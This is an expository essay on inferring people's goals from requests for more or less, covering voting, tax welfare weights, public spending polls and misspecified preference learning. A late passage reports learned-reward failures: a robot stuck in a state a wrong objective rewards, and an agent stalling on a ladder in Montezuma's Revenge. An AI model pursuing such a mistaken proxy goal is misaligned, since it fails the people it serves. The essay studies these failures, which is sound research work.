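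An observer who took these numbers literally would think that the client wanted no report and that Ben wanted 1,600 words. Ben even asks for a longer report than the present one when he wants a shorter one. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*, prove that this is typical of averaging. If everyone wants a different result and nobody can gain by changing only their own answer, at most one person names a number other than the minimum or maximum allowed, and that person gets exactly what they want. An observer who knows about the averaging can therefore work out that Ben wants 800 words and that the client wants fewer.

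Elections can give voters a similar incentive. Kedar (2005) argues in *When Moderate Voters Prefer Extreme Parties* that where parties have to share power, voters expect compromise to weaken the effect of their vote, and many compensate by backing a party more extreme than themselves. A moderate left-wing Swede might support the Left Party for fear that the Social Democrats will ally with the Center Party and privatise. An observer who assumed that each vote showed the voter's ideal policy would overestimate how extreme the voters were. Voters have less reason to compensate where one party usually governs alone, so the same vote can reflect different preferences in different countries.

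### Reference points and paired changes

People often judge a change as a gain or a loss from what they have now. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, as one of the systematic ways people depart from maximising a fixed objective.

Suppose a client values a chart at 3 points and the 100 words of space it uses at 2, but counts every loss double. If the draft contains the chart, the client refuses to drop it, because the loss of 6 outweighs the gain of 2. If the draft doesn't contain it, the client refuses to add it, because the loss of 4 outweighs the gain of 3. An editor who starts from the draft without the chart will wrongly conclude that the client values the chart less than the space. Asking from a different draft is a good way to locate a fixed ideal, but here it also changes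 the reference point from which the client counts losses, so the two answers conflict.

A person may also want one change only if another comes with it. Suppose a chart could replace a paragraph of figures in a client's report. Cutting the paragraph alone lowers the report's value to the client by 2 points because readers lose the figures, and adding the chart alone lowers it by 1 because the chart repeats them, but doing both raises it by 4. The client says "cut that paragraph" and assumes that the chart will follow. An editor who only cuts the paragraph makes the report worse. Even one who also adds the chart can wrongly conclude that the cut helped by itself, as with the charts and captions that always came together, and go on to cut similar paragraphs without replacing them with charts.

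Asking about smaller changes wouldn't reveal the connection. For small changes $v$ and $w$ to a smooth objective with gradient $g$, the effects simply add up:

$$g \cdot (v + w) = g \cdot v + g \cdot w.$$

Two harmful changes can add up to an improvement only if they are large enough to interact. An editor has to show the client the whole replacement.

### Preferences that form during the question

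The client may have had no opinion about the technical level until the editor asked. *One-step hypothetical preferences*, a post on LessWrong, argues that few of a person's preferences are present at any given moment. A short question makes the person imagine a simplified version of the situation and judge that, and different wording can make them imagine a different version. "Should we make it easier for newcomers?" might make the client think of a confused reader, while "Should we take out the detail that specialists want?" makes them think of an annoyed one. The client could say yes to the first and no to the second, although both describe the same edit. An editor who asked only one of them would mistake the answer for a settled preference.

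A commenter asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to choose. The post's author replied that they do a bit of both, and that the answers will sometimes contradict each other, but not randomly, so the pattern of contradictions is informative. The commenter also suggested that a person might answer at random and find reasons for the answer later. If so, asking the client again would be a poor test, because the client would repeat an answer that the editor's first question had created.

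Tan and colleagues think that people generally construct their preferences from reasons and values. On this view, a client who asks for a "less technical" draft has reached a conclusion about that draft, perhaps because they want to help newcomers. The reason is a better guide to the next report than the request is, since newcomers may not read that report.

### The case for judging at the margin

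One response to these difficulties is to ask only which small change would help, not what the ideal would be. *Consider which direction of change would be an improvement* takes this approach to a dispute over effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. The post argues that people should clearly be, in general, slightly more impartial and slightly more attentive to numbers and cost-effectiveness than they are now, and that even those who reject the movement's most demanding doctrines can accept this. In the same way, Ana and Ben can agree to shorten a 1,000-word report even though Ben would stop at 800 words and Ana would keep cutting indefinitely.

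*Ethics Needs A Marginal Revolution* adds that small comparisons are more reliable because people can't picture very large quantities. To demonstrate, the post understates a huge number by a factor of 10,000, then points out that the reader probably didn't notice. It then uses small comparisons to overturn a large one. Many people think a world of 10 billion excellent lives is better than any number of lives barely worth living. But they may accept losing one happy moment to add 100 lives barely worth living. If they accept that trade every time, they end up with the world they considered worse.

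A small comparison can help choose the next step, but a chain of them is a good guide to distant states only if the errors don't build up and the preferences fit a single objective. The client with circular preferences approved every revision while the report shrank by half. People also disagree about the small comparisons themselves. One commenter accepted the post's reasoning about a limit on well-being but found the implications plausible, while the author found them absurd. The commenter concluded that well-being clearly has a limit.

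According to the post on directions, the direction someone asks for is highly suggestive of their overall preferences but not always decisive, because a better state may lie beyond worse ones. For example, the client likes both the full report and a 200-word summary, but likes the lengths in between less. Going through the worse states can be worth it if we are sufficiently confident of getting all the way. In politics, people have to live through those states, but an editor can skip them by writing the summary and showing it to the client.

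### Whether there is a complete ranking to find

An editor can follow small requests without settling where they lead, and Tan and colleagues doubt that this question always has an answer. Their example is someone choosing between staying in a democracy, with a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option without finding them equally good, which Tan and colleagues call a preferential gap. No single objective can represent this gap, because it would give each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

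A small improvement to one option should break a tie, but it may not resolve a gap. If a client finds two drafts exactly equal, a slightly better title on one should settle the choice. If the client notices the better title and still can't choose, the drafts weren't equal.

A client may want a report to be both thorough and readable without having any settled view of how much of one to give up for the other. Suppose 900 words is best for thoroughness and 300 for readability, and the report gets worse on each count as it moves away from that length. At 1,000 words, cutting to 900 would improve both. Between 300 and 900, a cut makes the report more readable but less thorough, and the client has no preference about which way to go.

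An editor who relies on small requests learns only whether the client wants the current draft to be longer or shorter. Such an editor would cut a 1,000-word draft to 900 words and stop, or expand a 100-word note to 300 words and stop. Each revision is an improvement, but the final length depends on the starting draft, and neither length is the client's ideal.

An editor who assumes that the client has a complete objective will look for its peak. If the editor treats the missing preference between 300 and 900 words as a tie and assumes that the objective is symmetrical, they will put the peak at 600 words, although the client has said nothing in favour of that length.

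Tan and colleagues would have a system represent the gap, for instance by keeping a separate score for each value. The editor would then infer that the client wants between 300 and 900 words, and would ask the client to choose. Separate scores are less compact, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that compactness is part of what makes utility functions useful. The original client does have an ideal of 600 words at level 3, so small requests and a fitted objective both lead to the right draft. An editor who kept the two values separate might ask this client questions that a single score would have answered.

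If a client's request differs from their overall preferences and the editor asks them to choose, the client may decide that the readers are busy and pick 300 words. The editor should deliver 300 words, but shouldn't conclude that the client had wanted 300 all along.

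## Reading goals from demands for more or less in public policy

Like "make it shorter", "spend more on schools" doesn't specify where to stop. Pollsters collect requests like this from whole countries. Since 1973, interviewers for the General Social Survey have asked Americans whether the country is spending "too much, too little, or about the right amount" on health, welfare, defence and other programmes, but not what the right amount would be.

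### The gap and the level

Political scientists call the answer to such a question a relative preference, because it compares the level of spending a person wants with the present one. The wanted level itself is an absolute preference. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, relates the two by

$$R_t = P^*_t - P_t.$$

Here $P_t$ is spending in year $t$, $P^*_t$ is the level the public prefers, and $R_t$ is its demand for more. The name comes from the thermostat, which turns the heat on when the room is too cold and off once it is warm enough. Demand can change because the preferred level has changed or because spending has changed.

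Suppose 20% of voters want a country to spend £80 billion a year on schools, 30% want £100 billion, 30% want £110 billion and 20% want £130 billion. Each voter answers "about right" if actual spending is within £5 billion of the amount they want.

| Situation | Too little | About right | Too much | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending is £90 billion | 80% | 0% | 20% | +60 |
| Spending rises to £105 billion | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0 |
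| The same rise, but everyone now wants £5 billion more than before | 50% | 30% | 20% | +30 |

Between the first two rows, the share of voters asking for more falls from 80% to 20%, although nobody has changed their mind about schools. In the last row, every voter wants a bigger school budget than before, yet the share asking for more is still lower than in the first row.

Wlezien uses the net figure, which is the share saying "too little" minus the share saying "too much". It is zero when spending is £105 billion, the median of the amounts these voters want. So if spending passes through the preferred level while preferences stay the same, the polls show roughly where that level is, much as an editor can bracket a client's ideal length by showing them a short draft and a long one. Other values of the net figure are hard to convert into money. Raising spending from £105 billion to £120 billion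 would lower it by 60 points, but the next £15 billion would lower it by only 20.

### Estimates from American polls

Wlezien tested the model by comparing yearly changes in net support with changes in the money Congress appropriated from 1977 to 1991. Nobody can observe the preferred level directly, so the test needed a stand-in for it. For defence this was $D$, the percentage of Americans who disliked the Soviet Union minus the percentage who liked it. The estimated equation is

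$$\Delta R_t = 11.53 + 0.66\,\Delta D_t + 0.60\,\Delta D_{t-1} - 2.70\,A_t,$$

where $A_t$ is the percentage change in defence appropriations after inflation. A 10% increase therefore went with net support 27 points lower than it would otherwise have been. The constant suggests that the preferred level was also drifting upwards. With feelings about the Soviet Union unchanged, appropriations had to grow by about 4.3% a year just to keep net support steady.

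The equation accounts for 84% of the variation, which is less impressive than it sounds because four coefficients were fitted to only 15 yearly observations. But the response to appropriations weakens only slightly, to −2.46, when 1981 and 1982, the years appropriations grew fastest, are left out. Hartley and Russett had found no such response in 1992. Wlezien attributes this partly to their averaging all of a year's polls together, which hides a reaction that mostly comes just after the budget decision.

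The public reacted much less to social spending. Across five programmes (big cities, education, the environment, health and welfare), a 1% rise in a programme's own appropriations lowered net support for it by 0.03 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Only welfare showed a reliable response to its own appropriations. A 1% rise in the total for the five programmes lowered net support for each by 0.18 points. This makes it harder to infer the preferred health budget from answers about health, because demand for more health spending can fall when the government spends more on something else.

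When fear of the Soviet Union raised the preferred level of defence spending, net support for social programmes fell. Wlezien concludes that defence preferences affect support for social programmes, but not the reverse. The evidence against a reverse effect is thin. Both estimated effects are −0.10, but the standard error for the effect of social preferences on defence is 0.86, so the data can't rule out a large positive or negative effect.

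Wlezien and Soroka later extended the research to Canada and the United Kingdom. They also studied how people who don't read budgets could react to them. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), they report that television and newspapers give a good signal of which way policy is heading, and that the public as a whole responds to it, not just its best-informed members. But the direction of change is easier to know than the level. Americans who think foreign aid takes a fifth of the budget could notice a cut and still be far off about how much remains.

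### A preferred level that moves

*What moves (spending) mood?* (Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin, 2025) repeated the test on education, the environment, health and welfare for 1976 to 2019, using economic output as a stand-in for the preferred level. Demand for more spending rose with output. It fell by about 2.4 points within the year for each extra $100 billion of total social spending (in 2012 dollars). Spending on the programme itself again had no reliable effect overall.

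Output and total social spending had a correlation of 0.95 over the period. If preferred and actual spending rise together, the gap between them can stay much the same for forty years, and so can the poll results. A public that wanted the same budget throughout, and got it, would produce similar polls. Van Hauwaert and colleagues conclude that preferred spending rose substantially, but the survey answers alone couldn't have shown this, so the conclusion depends on output being a good stand-in for preferred spending.

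The model did badly for education, where neither output, nor spending, nor the president's party had a statistically reliable effect. Party did matter for the other three programmes. Across all four, with spending held constant, net support was about 3.1 points lower under a Democratic president than under a Republican one, a difference as large as the effect of roughly $146 billion of extra social spending. Wlezien had found no party effect in the earlier data. Perhaps people now take the president's party as a sign of what is happening to spending, or perhaps they are reacting to laws that don't show up in appropriations. If they are relying on party, their answers measure the gap between the spending they want and the spending they guess is happening.

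The polls also let people ask for more in one area without accepting less in another or higher taxes, as Van Hauwaert and colleagues point out. Lindqvist, Persson and Sundell (2025), in *What Are the Economic Consequences of Aligning Policies with Public Opinion?*, combined surveys from several countries with fiscal statistics and found that publics generally want more spending in most areas and lower taxes for most citizens. People may sincerely want each change if everything else stays the same, but a finance minister has to make trade-offs and would learn more if respondents gave a complete budget that adds up.

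### From a small tax change to a welfare weight

Economists use complete tax systems to infer how much a government cares about people with different incomes. They express this as welfare weights. A person's weight is the value, in euros of public money, that the government places on giving that person one more euro. If a cleaner has a weight of 2 and a surgeon a weight of 0.5, the government would be just willing to take €4 from the surgeon to give the cleaner €1.

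Optimal tax theory normally derives the best taxes from weights placed on gains to different people. The inverse-optimum method works backward from a tax system to the weights under which no small change would be an improvement. If the system's designers thought it was the best one available, those weights show how they traded off one person's gain against another's, much as a purchase shows how a shopper trades off two goods.

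Suppose a party proposes a marginal rate (the tax rate on the next euro earned) of 50% for incomes around €40,000. Then imagine raising the rate to 51% only on income between €40,000 and €41,000.

The 300,000 people who earn more than €41,000 each pay €10 more, which comes to €3 million. Their reward for an extra euro of work is the same as before, so assume that they carry on as they were. The 20,000 people whose incomes fall within the slice now keep 49 cents of an extra euro instead of 50, which is 2% less. If their earnings fall by a quarter of that percentage, each earns about €200 less and pays about €100 less tax, so the government loses €2 million. (The few euros that these people pay on their own part of the slice make little difference.)

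The change would therefore take €3 million from people with higher incomes and bring in €1 million. If the party has already found its best tax system, it must be indifferent to this change. It therefore values €3 million in those people's hands the same as €1 million of public money, which means their average weight is one-third.

In general, the average weight of everyone earning more than $z$ is

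$$\bar G(z) = 1 - \varepsilon\,\frac{z f(z)}{1-F(z)}\,\frac{T'(z)}{1-T'(z)}.$$

$T'$ is the marginal rate, $\varepsilon$ is how strongly earnings respond to it (a quarter in the example), $f(z)$ is the density of people at income $z$, and $1-F(z)$ is the share who earn more. Sher (2021) gives the same condition solved for the tax rate.

The weight of one income group comes from comparing neighbouring slices. Suppose that the same change between €41,000 and €42,000 would take €2.8 million from the 280,000 people above that slice, and that lower earnings would cost the government €1.9 million. The money taken is then worth €0.9 million to the party instead of €1 million. The difference is due to the 20,000 people who would pay the first tax in full but not the second. Their €0.2 million is worth €0.1 million to the party, so their weight is 0.5. With very thin slices, this becomes

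$$g(z) = 1 + \frac{1}{f(z)}\,\frac{d}{dz}\left[\varepsilon\,z f(z)\,\frac{T'(z)}{1-T'(z)}\right].$$

The expression in brackets is the revenue lost because people earn less. The weight is above 1 where this loss grows with income and below 1 where it shrinks.

### The Dutch parties' proposals

Dutch politics provides unusually good data for this method. In 1986, three parties asked CPB, the Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis, to work out the economic effects of their election platforms. CPB has continued the practice, and its *Charting choices 2003-2006* lists revealing the parties' preferences as one of its results.

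In *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties*, Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman (2017) calculated weights from the proposals that four parties submitted before the 2002 election. An earlier version, *Redistributive Politics and the Tyranny of the Middle Class* (Zoutman, Jacobs and Jongen, 2016), describes the data, which include the earnings of 29,229 employees, the marginal rates that each party's plan would create after accounting for subsidies and tax credits, and the estimates of people's responses to tax that CPB used at the time. The full formula also covers income effects and the decision whether to work, but these hardly change the weights.

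| Party | Some of its proposals | Departure from existing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Socialist Party (SP) | Most tax rates up 3 points, a new 72% rate above €213,358, higher benefits | 13.6% |
| Labour Party (PvdA) | A larger tax credit for workers, withdrawn at higher incomes | 2.5% |
| Christian Democrats (CDA) | More subsidies for health care and children that depend on income | 5.1% |
| Conservative liberals (VVD) | Top rate down 3 points, a larger tax credit for workers | 1.8% |

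The last column gives the variance of the party's departures from the weights implied by the existing tax system, as a share of the variance of those weights.

As expected, all four parties give the poor more weight than the rich, and the two left-wing parties do so more than the two right-wing ones. But under every party's plan, the weights rise from the working poor to people earning about €30,000, near the most common income, and fall only after that. Taken literally, these weights imply that even the Socialist Party would like to move money from the working poor to the middle class. The pattern arises because marginal rates rise over the same range of incomes as the number of earners, so the revenue loss grows quickly. It persists when the assumed responses to tax are 50% stronger or weaker. It also appears in the existing system for every household type that Jacobs and colleagues examined,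 except second earners with children.

The other anomaly is that Zoutman and colleagues found slightly negative weights for the rich, though the published version describes them as close to zero. A negative weight means that the top rate is so high that lowering it would raise revenue and leave the rich better off too. This result depends heavily on how strongly the highest earners are assumed to respond to tax. With the study's average responses, a top rate of 60% implies a weight of about −0.11 for them. If they responded half as strongly, the same rate would imply about 0.45.

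Zoutman and colleagues also emphasise how little the parties differ from the existing system, calling the heated debate about redistribution "mostly hot air". But variances make the differences look smaller than they are. In standard deviations, the Socialist Party's departures are about 37% as large as the spread of the existing weights, and the conservative liberals' are about 13%.

### Whether the parties chose their best system

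All these weights depend on the assumption that each proposal is optimal by the party's own standards. Some details of the proposals make this hard to believe. The Socialist Party would withdraw a child subsidy completely at an income of €90,000, which produces a sudden rise and fall in the weights around that point. Taken literally, these weights mean that the party cares much more about families just below €90,000 than about families just above it, but it more likely chose that threshold because it is a round number.

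The parties may also have had a different idea of what their taxes would do. CPB reported the budget effects of their proposals without allowing for changes in behaviour, and Zoutman and colleagues think this may explain the top rates. A party that relied on those figures would expect a higher top rate to raise revenue even when it would reduce it. The problem also affects the weights at other incomes, since someone who believed that earnings never respond to tax would put $\varepsilon = 0$ in the formula, which makes everyone's weight 1 whatever the tax rates. The same proposal therefore implies different values depending on what the party believed, as with the client who missed the errors in a draft.

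The parties' weights are close to those of the existing system because the parties change only a few items in the tax code. A party that left the code alone would get exactly the existing weights, whether it admired the code or had never thought about it. Suppose the party in the example inherited the 50% rate and proposes 51%. The method assumes that 51% is the party's ideal, which gives an average weight of 0.31 for those above the slice. If the party would prefer a still higher rate but expects to need coalition partners, its proposal shows only that the weight is no higher than 0.31, and it could be zero.

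Zoutman and colleagues suggest several political reasons of this kind. Parties need votes from the crowded middle of the income distribution, and those that will have to govern together may avoid extreme positions. (Voters who expect a compromise may have the opposite incentive, to overstate what they want.) The researchers therefore don't claim to separate ideology from strategy, and in the published version they call the numbers "political weights". These weights may be a good guide to what a party will do, since in one coalition 92% of the measures came from the two governing parties' election programmes. But they are weaker evidence of what the party would do without these political constraints.

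A stronger test would use the weights from one election to predict which small tax changes the same party would support at the next. The study covers only one election, so it can't show whether the predictions would hold.

### Weights after a large reform

Even a party that has found its best tax system reveals only the weights that apply under that system. Suppose a party's weights are inversely proportional to income after tax, so that someone with €20,000 has twice the weight of someone with €40,000. For each euro taken from the richer person, the poorer one gains only 70 cents, because the transfer lowers earnings. An analyst who treats the ratio of 2 to 1 as fixed will always recommend another transfer, since those 70 cents count double. The party itself would stop after taking about €5,700. The incomes would then be about €34,300 and €24,000, and the ratio of the weights would have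 fallen to 1.43, so a further transfer would no longer be worth the loss.

A large reform would also change how many people earn each income and how they respond to tax. Jacobs and colleagues built a model that allows for these changes and got almost the same weights as from the simple formula. They suggest this may be because the parties' proposals were so close to the existing system. The agreement is therefore no evidence that the formula would work for a drastic reform.

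An analyst who knows how the weights depend on income can allow for the first problem, but a more general kind of weight makes this much harder. Saez and Stantcheva (2016), in *Generalized Social Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, proposed letting the weights reflect ideas of fairness that don't come from any overall objective. Someone might, for example, give less weight to income that people owe to luck. A tax system then counts as optimal if no small reform that leaves the budget balanced would increase the weighted sum of gains and losses. Because the test covers only small reforms, two very different tax systems could both pass it, and it wouldn't rank them.

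Sher (2024), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*, proves that the problem is more serious than a missing ranking. Judgements about small tax reforms add up to judgements about large reforms, and these contradict each other unless the welfare weights have a utilitarian structure.

A government whose weights lack that structure can approve a series of changes that brings it back to where it started, as the client choosing between charts, examples and quotations did. Suppose it sets the weight of each of three equally large groups of public employees equal to another group's after-tax income in thousands of euros. It uses teachers' income for nurses, police officers' income for teachers, and nurses' income for police officers.

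| | Nurses | Teachers | Police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 25 | 25 |
| After moving 15 from nurses to police | 25 | 25 | 40 |
| After moving 15 from police to teachers | 25 | 40 | 25 |
| After moving 15 from teachers to nurses | 40 | 25 | 25 |

Initially, police officers have a weight of 40 and nurses a weight of 25, so moving a euro from a nurse to a police officer is an improvement. This remains true until the weights are equal, when the nurses are down to 25. The same reasoning justifies the other two reforms. Each keeps the budget balanced, the government approves of every euro moved, and everyone ends up where they began. This can't happen in the utilitarian case, where each group's weight depends only on its own income and falls as that income rises. An analyst who has measured such weights at many incomes can add them up to judge a large reform. With the comparative weights,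 how the analyst judges a large reform depends on the order in which they consider the small ones.

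## How a system becomes confident in the wrong goal

A writing system can become almost certain of a goal that the user doesn't have, even if it follows the rules of probability exactly and receives only truthful requests. This can happen when the system is misspecified, meaning that the user's true goal isn't among the candidates it considers.

### From ten requests to an empty page

Suppose the system considers only two objectives, "shorter is always better" and "longer is always better". It starts with even odds and assumes that one request in ten is a slip. Ben, the user, wants 800 words. The system shows him ten drafts, with lengths of 850, 950 and so on up to 1,750 words, and he says "shorter" each time.

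Each "shorter" has a probability of 0.9 if shorter is always better and 0.1 if longer is, so it multiplies the odds by 9. After ten requests, the odds that shorter is always better are

$$9^{10} = 3{,}486{,}784{,}401$$

to one. The best report under that objective is an empty page.

The system could not detect its mistake from Ben's replies. If shorter really were always better, ten out of ten would have a probability of 35%, so the result would not look unusual. The enormous odds show only that one candidate predicts the replies much better than the other.

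Now suppose the system considers single-peaked objectives instead, with targets at every multiple of 100 words from 0 to 2,000. (Within this range, a target of 0 is the same as "shorter is always better".) All nine targets from 0 to 800 predict "shorter" for every draft Ben saw, so his requests don't change their relative odds. If all the targets start out equally likely, each of these nine ends up with a probability of about 11%, for a total of 98.6%. The system has good evidence that 850 words is too long, but none about how much too long. If it picks the length with the smallest expected distance from the target, it will send Ben 400 words.

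### Where belief settles

More replies don't necessarily help. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions belief ends up confined to a particular set of candidates even if all of them are wrong. According to *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006), belief gathers near the candidates with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. If $P(a)$ is the true frequency of reply $a$ and $Q(a)$ is the frequency a candidate predicts, this divergence is

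$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

Suppose the earlier system with two candidates shows Ben drafts of random lengths between 0 and 2,000 words. He says "shorter" 60% of the time and "longer" 40% of the time. The divergence is 0.31 for "shorter is always better" and 0.75 for "longer is always better". Both describe Ben poorly, but the first is closer. After 100 replies in these proportions, the odds in its favour are $9^{20}$, or about 12 billion billion, to one.

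"Nearest" here means best at predicting Ben's replies to the drafts he saw. The divergence doesn't measure what happens when the system acts on a candidate, so the nearest one can still lead the system to produce an empty page.

Two wrong candidates can also be equally close to the truth. If the drafts have at most 1,600 words, Ben says "shorter" half the time, and neither candidate fits his replies better than the other. Yet after 100 replies there is about a three-in-four chance that the odds favour one of them by more than 6,000 to one, because four more replies of one kind than the other are enough to produce those odds. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes the same effect with two equally bad candidates. As Ben keeps replying, the odds will swing back and forth forever. Berk gave an example in which belief also never settles, which can't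 happen under the same conditions if the model is correct.

*On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) shows with examples that even the result about the nearest candidate needs further assumptions when there are infinitely many candidates. The 2014 paper cites a case where belief stays on bad candidates forever, although the bad candidate with the most belief keeps changing.

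The system may also choose the drafts that Ben replies to. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) studies learners whose own actions produce their data, and notes that these actions sometimes never converge. Suppose the system acts on its odds of 3.5 billion to one and sends Ben an empty page. He says "longer", which the system treats as probably a slip, so it sends another empty page. Ten such complaints bring the odds back to even. After the eleventh, the system sends the longest report it can, and Ben says "shorter". From then on, it sends only empty pages and reports of maximum length.

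### Far from the drafts the user saw

A wrong objective may do little harm near the drafts it was inferred from. Suppose Ben's satisfaction with a report of $L$ hundred words is $-(L-8)^2$, and the system has the exact slope at 1,000 words but treats it as constant.

| Words cut | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 3 |
| 200 | 8 | 4 |
| 400 | 16 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 40 | −60 |

If the slope changes by at most $K$ per 100 words, a prediction for a cut of $s$ hundred words can be off by at most $\frac{1}{2}Ks^2$, and this limit grows with the square of the distance. An optimiser makes the problem worse because it searches for the state with the highest predicted score. When the prediction is a straight line, that state is always at the edge of what is possible, where the error can be largest.

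Small errors can also add up over time. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states, to which we can add numbers. A robot waits about 1,000 steps in a neutral state, loses 1 point passing through an intermediate state, collects 100 points at its goal and starts again. This earns about 0.1 points per step. Now suppose the robot has learned an objective that wrongly awards 5 points for each step in the intermediate state, perhaps because people approved when they saw it getting close to the goal. The robot will stay there permanently and lose 1 point per step, the worst average possible. Similarly, in an experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a program trained on people's choices between short clips climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stalled at the top. A writing system could make the same mistake by sending Ben only outlines after he praised one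 because it would lead to a good report.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) points out that some environments amplify even tiny errors in an objective, so we can't put a limit on such losses without knowing something about where the system will use the objective. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) adds that behaviour only partly reveals what someone believes about the consequences of their actions, which leaves uncertainty about what they would do in new circumstances.

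### After the user stops asking

Ben may not reply when he receives an 800-word draft. If the system treats "shorter" as a standing instruction and cuts another 100 words each round until he objects, it will have deleted the whole draft after eight more rounds without a reply.

Silence can be strong evidence. Suppose Ben asks for a change nine times out of ten when a draft is the wrong length, and one time in ten when it is right. One silence at 800 words favours a target of 800 over "shorter is always better" by 9 to 1, and three silences favour it by 729 to 1. A system that updates only on requests ignores this evidence.

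However, Ben may not have read the draft. If he misses half of his messages, three silences favour the target by only about 5 to 1. The system therefore needs an estimate of how often Ben would have spoken up, and a wrong estimate could make it overconfident that he is satisfied.

A robot method described below also updates only when a person pushes the arm. This does less harm than in Ben's case because the robot keeps its current plan between pushes rather than moving further in the direction of the last push.

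### Noticing that no candidate fits

When Ben saw drafts of all lengths, 40% of his replies contradicted the winning objective, although the system expected only 10% to be slips. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses this kind of mismatch as a warning.

This method uses the same choice rule as before, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\beta U}$, but estimates $\beta$ together with the objective instead of fixing it. If a candidate objective explains the person's behaviour well, its estimated $\beta$ is high. If all the candidates need a low $\beta$, which means the person would have to be acting almost at random, the right objective is probably not among them.

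In the first test, 12 people gave demonstrations by guiding a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's candidate objectives covered only efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people were asked to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right objective with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they were asked to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which no candidate covered, its confidence in every candidate was low. But from a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop. From one of these, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop.

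For corrections during a movement, the robot needs a quicker estimate. It compares the person's push $u$ with $u^*$, the weakest push that would have produced the same change in the features it knows about:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2)}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ is the weight the person is assumed to place on effort. A push straight down is an efficient way to bring the cup closer to the table, so $\hat\beta$ is high. If someone twists the arm to level the cup and happens to lower it slightly, a much weaker push would have lowered it just as far, so $\hat\beta$ is low. The robot then scales its update by the probability that one of its features explains the push.

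In a user study, 12 people corrected either the height of a cup or its angle. For each kind of correction, the robot's model included the relevant feature in one task but not in another. When the feature was missing, the new method kept the robot's motion significantly closer to the intended one than a method that learned from every push ($p = 0.001$). The two methods didn't differ significantly when the feature was included ($p = 0.9991$). Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method, but they didn't rate the robot better at understanding or completing the task. This makes sense, because a robot whose model leaves out angle can avoid learning the wrong lesson from a twist but can't learn to hold the cup level.

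In Ben's case, a system that estimated the slip rate from 100 replies would put it at 40%. That estimate alone would lower the odds for "shorter is always better" from 12 billion billion to one to about 3,300 to one. Those odds are still far too high, so the system should treat the 40% as a reason to stop rather than as a correction. If Ben had seen only drafts of 850 words or more, the estimated slip rate would be zero and the system would have no warning.

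### Wrong models of how people choose

A system can also go wrong if it has the right objective on its list but misunderstands how people pursue their objectives. *Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a person who looks only a few steps ahead walks to a nearby reward without seeing one further away. A system that assumes the person saw both will infer that the more distant reward can't be much better.

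Hong and colleagues ask how accurate the model of the person has to be. They first prove that, however small the model's error, there is a possible person whose most likely actions are exactly those in the data, but for whom the squared error in the inferred objective is more than half the largest possible. They construct this person by changing the person's behaviour only at the exact actions the system observed. They think real people are unlikely to be like this.

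Their second result assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downward by at least some amount $c$ as the objective's parameters $\theta$ change. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\,D(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi),$$

where $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the true and inferred parameters, and $\pi^*$ and $\tilde\pi$ are the person's behaviour and the model of it. Halving the error in the model therefore halves the limit on the error in the objective. The assumption rules out cases where someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla would switch to vanilla if chocolate became more valuable to them. Small errors in the model also caused only small errors in the objective in tests with grid worlds and a moon-landing game, including tests with human data.

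But this guarantee doesn't cover Ben's ten requests. The probability of "shorter" was the same for every target from 0 to 800, so it didn't curve and no positive $c$ exists. Hong and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the data identify the objective.

Recent work also finds that small mistakes can be harmless. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a demonstrator who is slightly wrong about the objective or more random than the system assumes. If a single objective close to the true one explains the demonstrator's behaviour in every environment, the learned objective works about as well as the demonstrator in new environments. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) looks for the exact conditions under which each common model of behaviour tolerates errors.

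A system's confidence is a poor guide to which of its errors are harmful. In simulations by Freedman and colleagues, a robot had to assume which options a person had chosen from. It tended to be overconfident if it left out options the person had, and underconfident if it included options the person didn't have, as long as the best option was in both the assumed and actual sets. But in another test, the robot was underconfident and badly wrong. The person had considered only routes that ended at a goal, while the robot assumed they had also rejected a route that stayed clear of lava.

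### Goals and mistakes can trade places

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a missing objective from a wrong model of how people choose. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour would not be enough to distinguish the two.

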